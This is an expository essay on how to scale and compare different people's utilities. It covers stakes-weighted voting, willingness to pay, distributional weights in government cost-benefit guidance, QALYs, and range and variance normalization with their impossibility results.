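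Flanigan and colleagues use distortion to measure how badly a voting rule can do. The rule chooses an option based only on voters' rankings, not their utilities. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the chosen option's total utility, across all utilities that fit the rankings. Without information about stakes, every rule that doesn't use chance has unbounded distortion, because if one voter prefers A and another prefers B, either might care a million times more than the other.

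Weighting votes by stakes reduces the worst case to m, the number of options. Plurality achieves this if each vote is weighted by the gap in utility between the voter's best and worst options, and the option with the most weighted first-place votes wins. If we set the utility of everyone's worst option to 0, each vote's weight equals the voter's highest utility. The winner has at least 1/m of the total weight, and everyone who voted for it gets their highest utility from it, so its total utility is at least 1/m of the sum of everyone's highest utilities. No option's total can exceed that sum.

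No rule of this kind can do much better, because rankings leave out too much. Suppose a city has four equal districts and five possible sites for a park, one in each district and one in the centre. All residents rank their own district's site first and the centre second. They may like the centre almost as much as their own site, or find it as useless as the sites in other districts. Everybody has the same stakes in both cases, so weighting the votes doesn't distinguish them. A rule that picks a district site gets a quarter of the possible total if people like the centre, and a rule that picks the centre gets nothing if nobody wants it. The best guarantee is therefore a ratio of 4, or m − 1.

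Allowing lotteries lowers the worst case to the order of √m, where m is the number of options. With 100 options, the factor drops from 100 to the order of 10. Stakes don't improve the worst case for most voting rules other than plurality, because those rules can elect an option that no voter ranks first.

Research on distortion often assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a voting rule's worst-case distortion is the same under this assumption as when voters can have any utilities and each vote is weighted by the sum of that voter's utilities. The idea is to replace a voter whose utilities add up to 5, for example, with five voters who each have the same ranking and a fifth of the utilities. Every option's total stays the same, every new voter's utilities add up to 1, and the ranking now has five votes. The same construction works for any measure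 of stakes that doubles when the utilities double, including the range.

Normalizing can still do harm when people's stakes really differ. Scaling the renters' 100 down to 1 leaves the totals unchanged only if each renter also gets 100 times as many votes as a homeowner. Without the extra votes, normalizing removes the difference in stakes that made the referendum's result look wrong.

Stakes weighting therefore needs the interpersonal comparison that normalization schemes try to avoid. Flanigan and colleagues reply that rough figures are enough. If the estimates distort people's relative stakes by at most some factor, the worst case gets worse by at most that factor. In the housing case, someone who put the renters' stakes at 10 instead of 100 would still accept the proposal, by 100 to 90. People may find it much easier to agree that losing a home matters at least ten times as much as a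 blocked view than to agree on an exact number.

Where even rough figures are unavailable or too controversial, they suggest a ballot with several issues at once. Each voter divides a fixed amount of voting power among the issues by giving them weights whose squares add up to at most 1. If voters are honest, have no idea how others will vote, and assume that doubling a vote's weight doubles its chance of being decisive, they do best to weight each issue in proportion to how much better their favourite option is than the average of the others. Someone with four times as much at stake in public transport as in potholes would give them weights of 0.97 and 0.24.

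That difference is again proportional to best minus mean. The normalization scheme divides by it, while here a vote's weight rises with it. But everyone has the same budget, so a person with a lot at stake in every issue has no more power overall than someone who hardly cares about any of them. The ballot equalizes people's influence over the whole list of issues instead of over each one, and whoever draws up the list has to include something that matters to everybody. Flanigan and colleagues also consider letting people buy votes, which would remove the fixed budget. They warn that poorer voters, to whom each dollar may matter more, would buy fewer votes than richer voters with the same stakes.

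## What if money or another shared good sets the scale?

A market in votes would measure how much people care by how much they pay. Economists do the same when they judge a project by adding up what everyone would pay for it. This is a case of marginal normalization, in which we choose a good that everyone values and a reference amount of it, then scale people's utilities so that a small increase from that amount counts the same for everyone.

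The size of a utility function is then its slope at the reference amount r:

N(u) = u′(r).

The slope is a permissible measure of size. It doesn't depend on anyone's best outcome or on their stakes relative to a default, so it still works when there is no highest possible income.

### Adding up what people would pay

Suppose a quieter street would raise Dev's utility by 0.01 and an extra dollar would raise it by 0.0001. Dev would pay about $100 for the quieter street, because 0.01 divided by 0.0001 is 100. For any small benefit, willingness to pay is the gain in utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Adding up willingness to pay is therefore the same as adding up utilities after marginal normalization, with money as the shared good and each person's present income as the reference point.

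Suppose Dev has an income of $10,000, his neighbour Helen has an income of $100,000, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of income. An extra dollar is worth 1 divided by income, or 0.0001 to Dev and 0.00001 to Helen. If a quieter street is worth 0.01 to each of them, Dev would pay about $100 for it and Helen about $1,000. Dividing each person's utility by the value they place on a dollar therefore multiplies Helen's utility by ten relative to Dev's, so a quieter street for Helen alone counts for more than one for nine people like Dev. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) calls this a bias against people with low incomes, since the same impact is counted as fewer dollars when it falls on them.

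"Ten times" is correct only if the two logarithms were already on a common scale, and we can't establish that from Dev's and Helen's choices between gambles. Someone who thought a dollar mattered equally to both of them would see no bias to correct. Using willingness to pay compares utilities between people implicitly, which may be why it seems neutral.

The equivalence with marginal normalization also fails for large benefits. If something would raise Dev's utility by 1, the scaled gain is $10,000, which is his whole income. The most he would pay for it is about $6,300, and he would want about $17,200 to go without it.

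The usual defence of adding up dollars is that a larger total makes compensation possible. If the winners gain more dollars than the losers lose, the winners could pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off, and no one would have to compare Dev's utility with Helen's. Peitler and Schlag grant that this is appealing. But if nobody makes the payments, some people are left worse off, and adding up dollars means counting each dollar they lose as equal to a dollar someone else gains.

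### Climate models and official guidance

Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the utility they get from an extra dollar. Economists call these Negishi weights, and they are the same weights that willingness to pay gives Dev and Helen.

Some climate-economy models that divide the world into regions, including versions of William Nordhaus's RICE model, use Negishi weights so that moving a dollar from one region to another leaves the weighted total of utilities unchanged. This removes any gain from redistribution. If a model maximized the unweighted sum of everyone's logarithmic utilities, the best policy would be to move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal, and climate policy would become secondary.

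The weights also affect how such a model counts climate damage. If a drought costs everyone 1% of their income, a person on $10,000 and a person on $100,000 lose the same amount of logarithmic utility, but the model counts the second person's loss as ten times as large. This is defensible if the aim is only to find an efficient path for emissions given the present distribution of income, but harder to defend if the aim is to decide how much the world should spend to prevent the drought.

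Distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis push the other way. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on judging proposals, an analyst may multiply a group's gains and losses by

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. A pound for the first group therefore counts as much as about six pounds for the second. Analysts who use weights must also show the unweighted results.

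The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra income loses value. When income rises by 1%, the value of another pound falls by about 1.3%. With an exponent of 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, the weights would exactly cancel Helen's tenfold advantage over Dev. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, in its February 2026 version, assumes this lower value when comparing people now with richer people later, although it lists plausible values up to 1.5. Using 1.0 to compare income groups as well would reduce the six pounds to four.

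Whatever the exponent, the formula assigns everyone the same relation between income and utility, so it ignores whether a particular poor person cares about money more or less than a particular rich one. The weights replace one interpersonal comparison with another that most people would probably find more believable.

The United States adopted a similar formula and then dropped it. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, revised its guidance, Circular A-4, to include weights with an exponent of 1.4. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, disputed that the formula represents society's values. In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* required the office to bring back the 2003 version. The office did so the next month, according to *Comparing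 the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

As a result, formal American analysis again treats a transfer from rich to poor as having no net benefit or cost. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, gives a tax example. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by some large partnerships and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the next administration proposed reversing part of the package, its analysis listed only one material economic effect, a saving of $163 million in paperwork. The lost tax revenue didn't count, because every dollar the government loses is a dollar some taxpayer keeps. Leiserson would stop requiring cost-benefit analysis for rules whose main purpose is to transfer money, which avoids the question of how much weight to give each person's gains and losses.

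### A monopolist with two prices

Peitler and Schlag compare the dollar scale with the zero-one scale in a case where the two recommend different policies. A monopolist sells one good to students and adults and can tell them apart. At a price of p dollars, students buy 2,000 − 50p units and adults buy 7,000 − 100p. Production costs nothing. The monopolist earns most by charging students $20 and adults $35. If the government bans separate prices, the monopolist earns most by charging everyone $30.

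Economists usually judge such a ban by consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. At $20, students buy 1,000 units. Willingness to pay falls in a straight line from $40 for the first unit to $20 for the last, so the surplus is half of $20 × 1,000, or $10,000. The same method gives the other figures.

| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
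| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| **Total surplus** | $71,250 | **$82,500** |
| Students' utility, zero-one scale | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' utility, zero-one scale | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| **Sum for one student and one adult** | **0.50** | 0.39 |

On the zero-one scale, 0 means buying nothing and 1 means getting the good at cost, which is zero here. At that price, students would get a surplus of $40,000 and adults $245,000, so under separate prices each group gets a quarter of its maximum surplus. Banning separate prices raises total surplus by $11,250. But if the groups are equally large, the ban lowers the sum of zero-one utilities, because students lose a larger share of their maximum surplus than adults gain.

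The adults could pay the students between $7,500 and $18,750 and leave both groups better off under the ban. Peitler and Schlag point out that such payments rarely happen, and they interpret the lower weight on adults' dollars as a way to account for this. Unlike total surplus, the zero-one rule also depends on how many people are in each group. If the demand curves stay the same but students make up less than about 29% of the customers, the ban is better on both measures.

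With equal groups, a dollar of student surplus counts as much as about six dollars of adult surplus. The ban loses whenever a student dollar counts for more than 2.5 adult dollars, since the students lose $7,500 and the adults gain $18,750. Under the British weights, the ratio would reach 2.5 if adults had roughly twice the students' income, so distributional weights might well give the same result here as the zero-one scale.

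The two methods would agree for different reasons. The British formula depends on income. The zero-one scale gives students' dollars more weight because students have less to gain from this good, whether because they are poor or because the product interests them less.

### Which good counts as money?

Consumer surplus has another problem, whether or not the zero-one scale is any better. Peitler and Schlag prove that its ranking can change depending on which good is used as money. Their proof needs only two people and two goods, and no prices.

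Rana likes one cheese as much as three loaves of bread. Omar likes one loaf as much as two cheeses. Under option A, Rana gets one cheese and Omar gets nothing. Under option B, Omar gets two loaves and Rana gets nothing.

| | Option A: a cheese for Rana | Option B: two loaves for Omar | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in loaves | 3 | 2 | **A** |
| Value in cheeses | 1 | 4 | **B** |

A is worth more if we measure in bread, and B is worth more if we measure in cheese. Switching scales changes the relative weight given to Rana and Omar, but not their preferences or the rate at which each would exchange one good for the other. The bread scale treats an extra loaf as equally important to both of them, and the cheese scale does the same for an extra cheese. These can't both be true, because Rana and Omar disagree about how many cheeses a loaf is worth.

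Peitler and Schlag conclude that consumer surplus violates neutrality, the requirement that an option's label not affect its ranking. Defenders of consumer surplus could reply that money is more than a label because, unlike a good such as cheese, everyone accepts it and can exchange it for almost anything.

Trade also removes much of the problem. If Rana and Omar can buy both goods at the same prices, each will adjust their shopping until an extra dollar's worth of either good is equally valuable to them. For small changes, it then makes no difference whether bread, cheese or dollars set the scale. This can't happen in the proof's example, because each person's rate of exchange between the goods stays the same however much they have.

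Some goods have different prices for different people. Suppose two workers can choose their hours, and one earns $10 an hour while the other earns $50. Each works until another free hour is worth about as much as another hour's pay. If we scale their utilities so that a free hour counts the same for both, $10 for the first worker counts as much as $50 for the second. On a dollar scale, the second worker's $50 would count five times as much as the first's $10. Everyone values both time and money, so symmetry doesn't determine which to use.

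### Equal slopes at the poverty line

Instead of changing the good, we could change the reference point. Adding up willingness to pay takes each person's present income as the reference, so a dollar counts the same for someone who has nearly nothing as for a billionaire. Fleurbaey and Zuber use one income for everybody, the poverty line, in a rule they call fair utilitarianism. If z is the poverty line, a person with income x gets

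[u(x) − u(z)] / u′(z).

Everyone's utility is then 0 at the line, and a small amount of extra money there adds the same utility for everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe this as a local version of the zero-one scale. If we fix everyone's utilities at two incomes near the line, then move the incomes closer together and shrink the gap between the utilities in proportion to the gap between the incomes, we end up with the same normalization.

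Lena and Felix differ in relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. Lena's is 1, so her utility is logarithmic. Felix's is 3, which makes him much more cautious. If we scale their utilities so that an extra dollar is worth 1 to each of them at a poverty line of $10,000, then at income x it is worth 10,000/x to Lena and (10,000/x)³ to Felix.

| Income | Extra dollar to Lena | Extra dollar to Felix | Lena's utility | Felix's utility |
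|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2 | 8 | −6,931 | −15,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $20,000 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 6,931 | 3,750 |

The more cautious person has the stronger claim to an extra dollar below the line and the weaker claim above it. Risk aversion therefore has a regular effect on priority, which Fleurbaey and Zuber found it lacks on the zero-one scale. If Lena and Felix have $10,000 to share, the rule gives Felix about $6,800. If they have $40,000, it gives him about $13,800.

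More generally, the rule leaves nobody below the line when there is enough money to bring everyone up to it, and gives nobody more than the line when there isn't. By contrast, Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that for some sets of preferences, the zero-one scale gives nearly all the money to one person, even if an equal division would have lifted everyone out of poverty.

The first of their two justifications is a transfer principle, which says that moving money from someone above the line to someone below it, without either of them crossing it, should never make things worse. Harsanyi's theorem already gives us a weighted sum, so we only have to find the weights. Suppose Lena is just below the line and Felix just above it. Moving a dollar from him to her must not lower the total, so at the line a dollar must add at least as much weighted utility for her as for him. If they change places, the same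 argument shows the reverse. The two amounts must therefore be equal, which is the rule's normalization. Larger transfers also satisfy the principle as long as nobody is risk-loving, because an extra dollar then never becomes more valuable to a person as their income rises.

The principle doesn't cover transfers between two people on the same side of the line, and it can't be extended to them. An extra dollar is worth 0.33 to Lena at $30,000 but only 0.125 to Felix at $20,000, so taking a dollar from her and giving it to him lowers the total, even though he is poorer. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that no ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and unanimity can count every transfer from richer to poorer as an improvement once people's risk preferences differ. They call their rule "maximally fair" in that sense. Someone who cares about all inequality, not only poverty, may see this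 as a reason to give up one of the other conditions.

The second justification compares populations with different members. It assumes there is a critical level of income such that, if everyone has that income, adding another person who also has it makes the population neither better nor worse. It also treats risk aversion as a burden, so if everyone faces the same gamble over income, replacing a member with a less cautious one should leave the population at least as well off.

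Under an even chance of $5,000 or $20,000, Lena's expected utility in the table is 0 and Felix's is −5,625, as this principle requires. If their utility curves met at the critical level with different slopes, they would cross there, and Felix would count as better off on one side of that level and under some small gambles. With equal slopes, his curve touches Lena's at that point and lies below it everywhere else. This argument doesn't assume that people are risk-averse, so it covers cases that the first one can't.

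The zero-one scale has the opposite effect. When incomes range from zero to a fixed maximum, it gives a cautious person higher utility than a bolder one at every income in between. Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that the scale can therefore count falling ill as an improvement if poor health makes people more cautious about money, as some evidence suggests. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has suggested setting 1 at the poverty line instead of at the best outcome. The cautious person then still counts as better off below the line, but worse off above it.

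Their own rule can also disadvantage sick people. Cautious people above the line have the weaker claim to extra money, so the rule implies only partial cover for the medical costs of people who are not poor. Fleurbaey and Zuber admit that it may be harsh to leave people with less income on top of the unpleasantness of being ill.

The harder problem is where to put the line. At an income of $15,000, an extra dollar is worth 0.67 to Lena and 0.30 to Felix if the line is $10,000. If the line is $20,000, the figures are 1.33 and 2.37, so the dollar goes to Felix instead of Lena. Doubling the line quadruples Felix's weight relative to Lena's. The transfer argument doesn't determine which line is correct, since a version of it applies at any income someone might call poverty.

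The population argument picks out a point, but perhaps the wrong one. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest treating the critical level as a subsistence income below which life is not worth living, and they show that it must equal the poverty line in the transfer principle. Official poverty lines in rich countries are surely higher than that, since most poor people there have lives well worth living. A line low enough for the population argument would leave many people whom governments regard as poor above it with the rich, where the transfer principle doesn't protect them.

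### A year of good health

In health economics, the shared good is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Health services use QALYs to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it.

The fractions usually come from surveys. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. To value one of its health states, interviewers can ask members of the public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers seven gives the state a value of 0.7. Researchers then average the answers or fit a statistical model to them.

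Setting being dead at 0 and a year in full health at 1 for everybody assumes that the difference between them is equally large for every person. People's answers can't show whether this is true, because the method measures other health states against that difference. But the assumption removes the advantage money gives to the rich. If Helen is richer than Dev, she might pay ten times as much for another healthy year, but on the health scale his year counts as much as hers. The scale also ignores any difference in how much they want to go on living, and many people would consider that right for a health service.

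Its effect on the survey averages is easier to overlook. Respondents can rate a health state as worse than being dead, which gives it a value below 0, so some people's answers spread over a much wider range than others'. The wider someone's range, the more they influence the average. Here are two invented respondents who disagree about whether severe pain or being unable to walk is worse:

| Health state | First respondent | Second respondent | Plain average | Average after equalizing ranges |
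|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Severe pain | 0.8 | −0.5 | **0.15** | 0.54 |
| Unable to walk | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.43 | **0.50** |
| Worst state | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first respondent's values for living states cover a range of 0.5 and the second's a range of 2. The plain average ranks severe pain as worse than being unable to walk, which agrees with the second respondent. The last column gives the first respondent four times the second's weight, so that the distance from the worst state to full health counts the same for both. Being unable to walk then ranks as worse than severe pain. Anyone who thinks a public survey should give each respondent an equal say has some reason to prefer the last column, but a healthy year then no longer counts the same for both respondents.

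The rescaling also moves the worst state from below dead to above it. Under the plain average, keeping a patient alive in that state counts as a loss. The health economist Paul Schneider has objected to this implication of negative values, since the patient may want to live whatever the public thinks of their condition. Equalizing the ranges makes the state's value positive here only because the first respondent rated it so highly. If both respondents had rated it below 0, its weighted average would have been negative under any positive weights.

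## Over which options should the scale be measured?

The rescaled averages in the health survey used each respondent's range over only the states in which a person is alive. If being dead also counts as an option, the first respondent's range doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the second's stays at 2. The first respondent then gets twice the second's weight instead of four times. The averages become 0.37 for severe pain and 0.47 for being unable to walk, so the two states swap places again even though the respondents' answers are the same.

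Range and variance normalization both divide by the spread of a person's utilities, so we first have to decide which options to count.

### Options that nobody would choose

Ann and Ben had six options. P, Q and R each win at some weights, while S, T and U can't win at any. Leaving some of them out changes Ben's relative weight. Q wins if that weight is between 0.5 and 1.25, and R wins if it is higher.

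| Options counted | Ben's weight, range | Winner | Ben's weight, variance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.00 | **Q** | 1.38 | **R** |
| Without S | 1.67 | **R** | 1.92 | **R** |
| Without U | 1.00 | **Q** | 1.14 | **Q** |
| Without T and U | 0.60 | **Q** | 0.63 | **Q** |

S affects the range because it is Ben's worst option. Without it, his utilities run from 4 to 10 instead of 0 to 10, so each of his units counts for more and R overtakes Q. T and U affect the variance because Ann values both at 0, far from most of her other options. Without them, her standard deviation falls from 4.10 to 2.28 and Ben's rises from 2.97 to 3.61. Leaving out U alone changes the winner under variance normalization.

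Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some power over the result. Under range normalization, Ben would like to remove S, and he could truthfully say that both of them prefer P to S.

One remedy is to measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, as Gonczarowski and Segev do in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. The frontier consists of the options and gambles that nobody can improve on for one person without making another worse off. For Ann and Ben, these are P, Q, R and some gambles between them. Both ranges are 6, so Q wins whether or not S, T and U are on the list. We also don't have to decide whether to include a catastrophe that everyone would suffer from. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Arrow called the ordinary zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because its result can depend on options off the frontier.

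The frontier can still change. If P, which loses under their rule, becomes unavailable, only Q, R and gambles between them remain on the frontier. Ann's range falls to 5 and Ben's to 4, which raises his weight to 1.25, and Q ties with R instead of winning.

### Scaling one menu at a time

The tie occurs because, when two people disagree about two options and we give both the same range, neither can outweigh the other.

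We can scale over the menu, meaning the options available in the decision at hand. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, follow Sen in calling this narrow scaling. Broad scaling uses the setting, meaning all the options that could arise. Narrow scaling is much easier, since we only need to know what people think of the options in front of them. But with two options, range and variance normalization always make everyone's gap between them the same size, so the decision becomes a majority vote.

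Three members of a reading group are choosing where to meet.

| | Library | Café | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Yuki | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1.2 | **1.9** | 1.1 |

With all three places available, the café wins easily under range normalization. If the park closes, Petra and Yuki outvote Sam and the group switches to the library, even though nobody has changed their mind about the library or the café. In the other two pairings, the café beats the park and the park beats the library, each by two to one.

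So the library beats the café, the café beats the park, and the park beats the library. If members propose one move at a time, the group can keep cycling through the three places, with a majority approving every move. If the proposals stop at some point, the meeting place is determined by whoever chose their order.

The pattern is an old voting paradox, which Arrow used to introduce his impossibility theorem in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). He saw it in the US Congress, where the proposals were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that it affects every narrow statistical method. In their example, three moral theories have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the options beat each other in a cycle, with theories holding 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 of the credence favouring the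 winners. They count this as a reason against narrow scaling, though not necessarily a decisive one.

They consider another defect more important. Narrow scaling can't treat any decision as mattering more to one party than to another. In an example from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021), four kindergarten children prefer option x to option y, and a fifth prefers y. The first four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has an illness that will kill her under x but that doctors will cure under y. If we scale over these two options, one extra toy counts as much as a life, and x wins by four to one.

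In another version of Pearce's example, the new information is about the children's preferences instead of the options. When asked to choose, the first four children say they guess x would be better and ask if they can go back to playing. The fifth says x would cause her a crisis from which she would probably never recover. Nobody's ranking has changed in this version either, and Pearce again leans towards y.

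Peitler and Schlag show how scaling over the setting could help. They add four options that are not available but could have been. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. Suppose that every child values death at 0, living with 1,001 toys at 1, and living with 1,000 toys at 0.999, and that the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys if she is cured. Then x totals 4 and y totals 4.995. The extra toy now counts for little because the scale for each of the first four children also includes their own death.

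But the answer depends on those imaginary deaths. If only the fifth child could ever fall ill, the worst outcome in the setting for each of the others might be 1,000 toys. Their range would again be the value of one toy, and x would win. Yet most of us would want to save her even if the other four were immune.

Menu dependence can be reasonable. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Sen in which a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple changes what taking one means, and fairness to a group may similarly depend on what is available. This would not justify menu dependence in the reading group's case, though, because the park's closure doesn't make going to the library any ruder or fairer.

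### Scaling over everything that could happen

If we scale over the whole setting, each person keeps the same scale across menus. The café beats the library 1.9 to 1.2 whether or not the park is open, and there are no cycles. However, we have to describe the setting.

Calculating variance requires a weight for each option as well as a list of options. If T and U get half the weight of Ann and Ben's other options, Ben's relative weight is 1.15 instead of 1.38, and Q wins instead of R. Sepielli suggested counting every conceivable option equally. This is difficult on moral views where an option's value depends on what else is available, because the option then has no single score to count.

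MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would average the variance over all the menus a person might face, weighting each menu by its probability under the person's prior, meaning the probabilities held before any evidence came in. If the weights were the person's current probabilities, the scale would move whenever the person learned something. Someone might then have to choose A while knowing that, once they had, they would wish they had chosen B.

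With several people, we have to ask whose prior to use. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that combining preferences requires shared probabilities anyway, since disagreement about probabilities already creates the conflict Mongin found between unanimity and expected utility. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open which probabilities a group should share. They also admit that people will often have very little idea where an option falls among all possible options. They defend broad scaling as a standard of what is correct, which need not be a procedure anyone can follow, but this defense doesn't help a group that has to decide soon.

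Range normalization uses only the best and worst options in the setting, and these can be very strange. Suppose Greta and Hugo have the same preferences, except that Greta also fervently wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. Everyday matters span 1 unit for each of them, and an odd number of stars is worth 9 more units to Greta, so her full range is 10. After scaling, everyday matters span 0.1 for her and still 1 for him. If they both want the last slice of cake, Hugo gets it because his wish counts ten times as much as hers.

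Nobody can change the number of stars, so Greta and Hugo might make exactly the same choices all their lives. Variance normalization is hardly better. If the number of stars is equally likely to be odd or even, and everyday life is equally likely to go as well as possible or as badly as possible, Greta's standard deviation is about nine times Hugo's.

Greta cares little about cake compared with stars, but this only compares two of her own wishes. She could just as well love cake as much as Hugo does and be in agony about the stars.

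We might exclude wishes that no decision could affect, or measure everyone's scale over the same set of familiar outcomes. Wishes about the stars are easy to exclude, but it is harder to decide whether to exclude someone's wish for peace in a distant country, which their choices may affect just as little. If we include it, this person gets less say over everything else than a neighbour who never thinks about the war.

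### Counting the same thing twice

To count options, we must also decide when two descriptions refer to the same option. We have seen that listing the beach twice gives the beach lover more weight under best minus mean. Under variance normalization, listing an option twice can instead reduce the weight of the person who favours it. If Ann and Ben list R, Ben's favourite, once with red tickets and once with blue ones, Ben's weight falls from 1.38 to 1.16 and R now loses to Q.

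Range normalization doesn't have this problem, since a copy of an option can't be better than the best or worse than the worst. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares range, variance, mean absolute difference, best minus mean and mean minus worst. Only the range is unaffected by copies, a property the essay calls cloning indifference. We could protect variance by dividing an option's weight among its copies, but we would have to know which options are copies, and we would need weights again.

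*Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises a subtler worry about plans that respond to irrelevant facts. Suppose a hiking club is planning for tomorrow, when rain and sunshine are equally likely. Zoe cares only about whether the club goes to the museum or the cinema if it rains. Yusuf cares only about whether it goes to the lake or the woods if the sun shines. If we count all four possible plans equally, Zoe and Yusuf have the same variance and the same weight.

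Now someone points out that a distant star may look slightly redder or slightly bluer tonight, and that the club could plan for rain after a red star separately from rain after a blue one. Nobody cares about the star's colour, but there are now eight plans, and in half of them Zoe gets her way after one colour and not after the other. These plans lie in the middle of her scale, so her variance halves and her weight rises by 41%. Yusuf's variance stays the same. The range, best minus mean and mean minus worst are all unaffected. In the essay, Armstrong considers this a big worry for variance, because we can't ignore facts that everyone agrees are irrelevant.

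### When to fix the scale

The options that are possible, or that we believe are possible, also change over time. In a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Wei Dai objected that news about the size of the universe could give total utilitarianism almost complete control of a person's decisions, or almost none.

Suppose someone has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a view on which only keeping promises matters. They think there is a 99% chance that the universe can support 10¹⁰ lives and a 1% chance that it can support 10²⁰. The expected stakes for total utilitarianism are therefore about 10¹⁸ lives. We scale these to 1, and do the same for the promise-keeping view, whose stakes are the same in either universe. If the universe turns out to be large, the stakes are 100 for total utilitarianism and 1 for the promise-keeping view. If it turns out to be small, the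 stakes for total utilitarianism are 0.00000001, while those for the promise-keeping view are still 1.

Armstrong suggested scaling separately for each possible universe size, so that the stakes are always 1 for both views. But he saw that the result is not a rescaling of the original function. Total utilitarianism implies that a decision in the large universe matters ten billion times as much as one in the small universe, and separate scaling removes this difference.

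The sudden shift may be less bad than it looks, because judged in advance, both views do better under a single scale than under a coin toss that lets each decide half the time. With a single scale, the promise-keeping view determines the choice in the small universe, which has a 99% chance of being the real one. The total view determines the choice in the large universe, where nearly all the value it counts is at stake. But a person who later learns that the universe is large could ask why a scale based on an outdated guess should still apply.

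If we rescale whenever something changes, the weights can jump for no good reason. Suppose a woman's court case ends tomorrow, and the verdict matters a hundred times as much to her as everything else combined. Today the verdict takes up nearly her whole range. If we rescale once the case is over, her other wishes will count about a hundred times as much as they do today, although she cares about them no more. Fixing the scale once avoids this, but then somebody has to choose when to fix it.

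### Arrow's condition has two parts

The choice between menu and setting turns out to be closely connected with Arrow's impossibility theorem. We met his independence condition in its usual form, in which the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each member ranks those two. Peitler and Schlag divide this into two requirements:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of the options on the menu must not depend on what anyone thinks of options that are not on it.
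- Menu independence: removing options from the menu must not change how the group ranks the rest.

Menu independence is part of Arrow's account of rational choice, though he never lists it as a condition. In that account, a group first ranks every option that could conceivably come up and then takes the highest-ranked one available.

Scaling over the menu satisfies the first requirement but violates the second, as happened in the reading group when the park closed. Scaling over the setting does the reverse, giving a stable ranking but letting Greta's opinion about stars affect who gets the cake. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy both requirements if it also obeys the expected-utility axioms, respects unanimity in the strong sense and treats all people alike.

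The reading group shows why, if we add the assumption that the rule treats all options alike. By menu independence, we can judge any two places as if they were the only ones. By the independence condition, we must then ignore what people think of anywhere else. All that remains is who prefers which, so the rule must settle every split of two against one in the same way. It has three possibilities, and each fails:

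- If the majority always wins, we get the cycle.
- If the minority always wins, we get the cycle in reverse.
- If such splits are always ties, the library ties with the café. Now suppose the library starts to offer free biscuits. All three members like it better than before, but Sam still prefers the café. The library with biscuits then ties with the café too, so it must tie with the library without biscuits, which violates unanimity.

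Peitler and Schlag respond by weakening one requirement at a time. They define an option as comparable to a set of other options if each person finds it exactly as good as some gamble over that set. The gamble can differ from person to person, so the option only has to lie between each person's best and worst options in the set. Dhillon and Mertens's test for redundant options is stricter, because everybody must find the option exactly as good as the same gamble. Among Ann and Ben's options, U is comparable to the other five. S is not, because Ben values S at 0 and all the other options above 0.

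In the first theorem, Peitler and Schlag keep the independence condition and weaken menu independence, so that the ranking must stay the same only when comparable options are removed. The only rule left is range normalization over the menu. In the second, they keep menu independence and weaken the independence condition, so that people's opinions about options outside the menu may matter unless those options are comparable to the rest. The only rule left is then range normalization over the setting. Variance normalization fails the weakened conditions, as we saw when removing only U changed the winner from R to Q.

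Both proofs need at least 2n + 4 options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules satisfy the conditions too. The kindergarten example has five children and only six options, so the theorems don't single out a rule for it. Allowing different numbers of toys would easily add enough options.

### Why the range comes out

The key step in the first proof concerns what Peitler and Schlag call polar options. Each is the best option on the menu for one person and equally bad for everyone else. If the menu consists of exactly one polar option for each person, the group must rank them all as equal.

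Suppose e is best for Ann, f is best for Ben, and the group ranks e at least as high as f. If Ann and Ben swap preferences, the group must still rank e at least as high as f, because it treats people alike. But e is now Ben's favourite and f is Ann's, so the options have swapped roles. If the options' labels don't matter, the group must also rank f at least as high as e in the original case, so it ranks the two equally.

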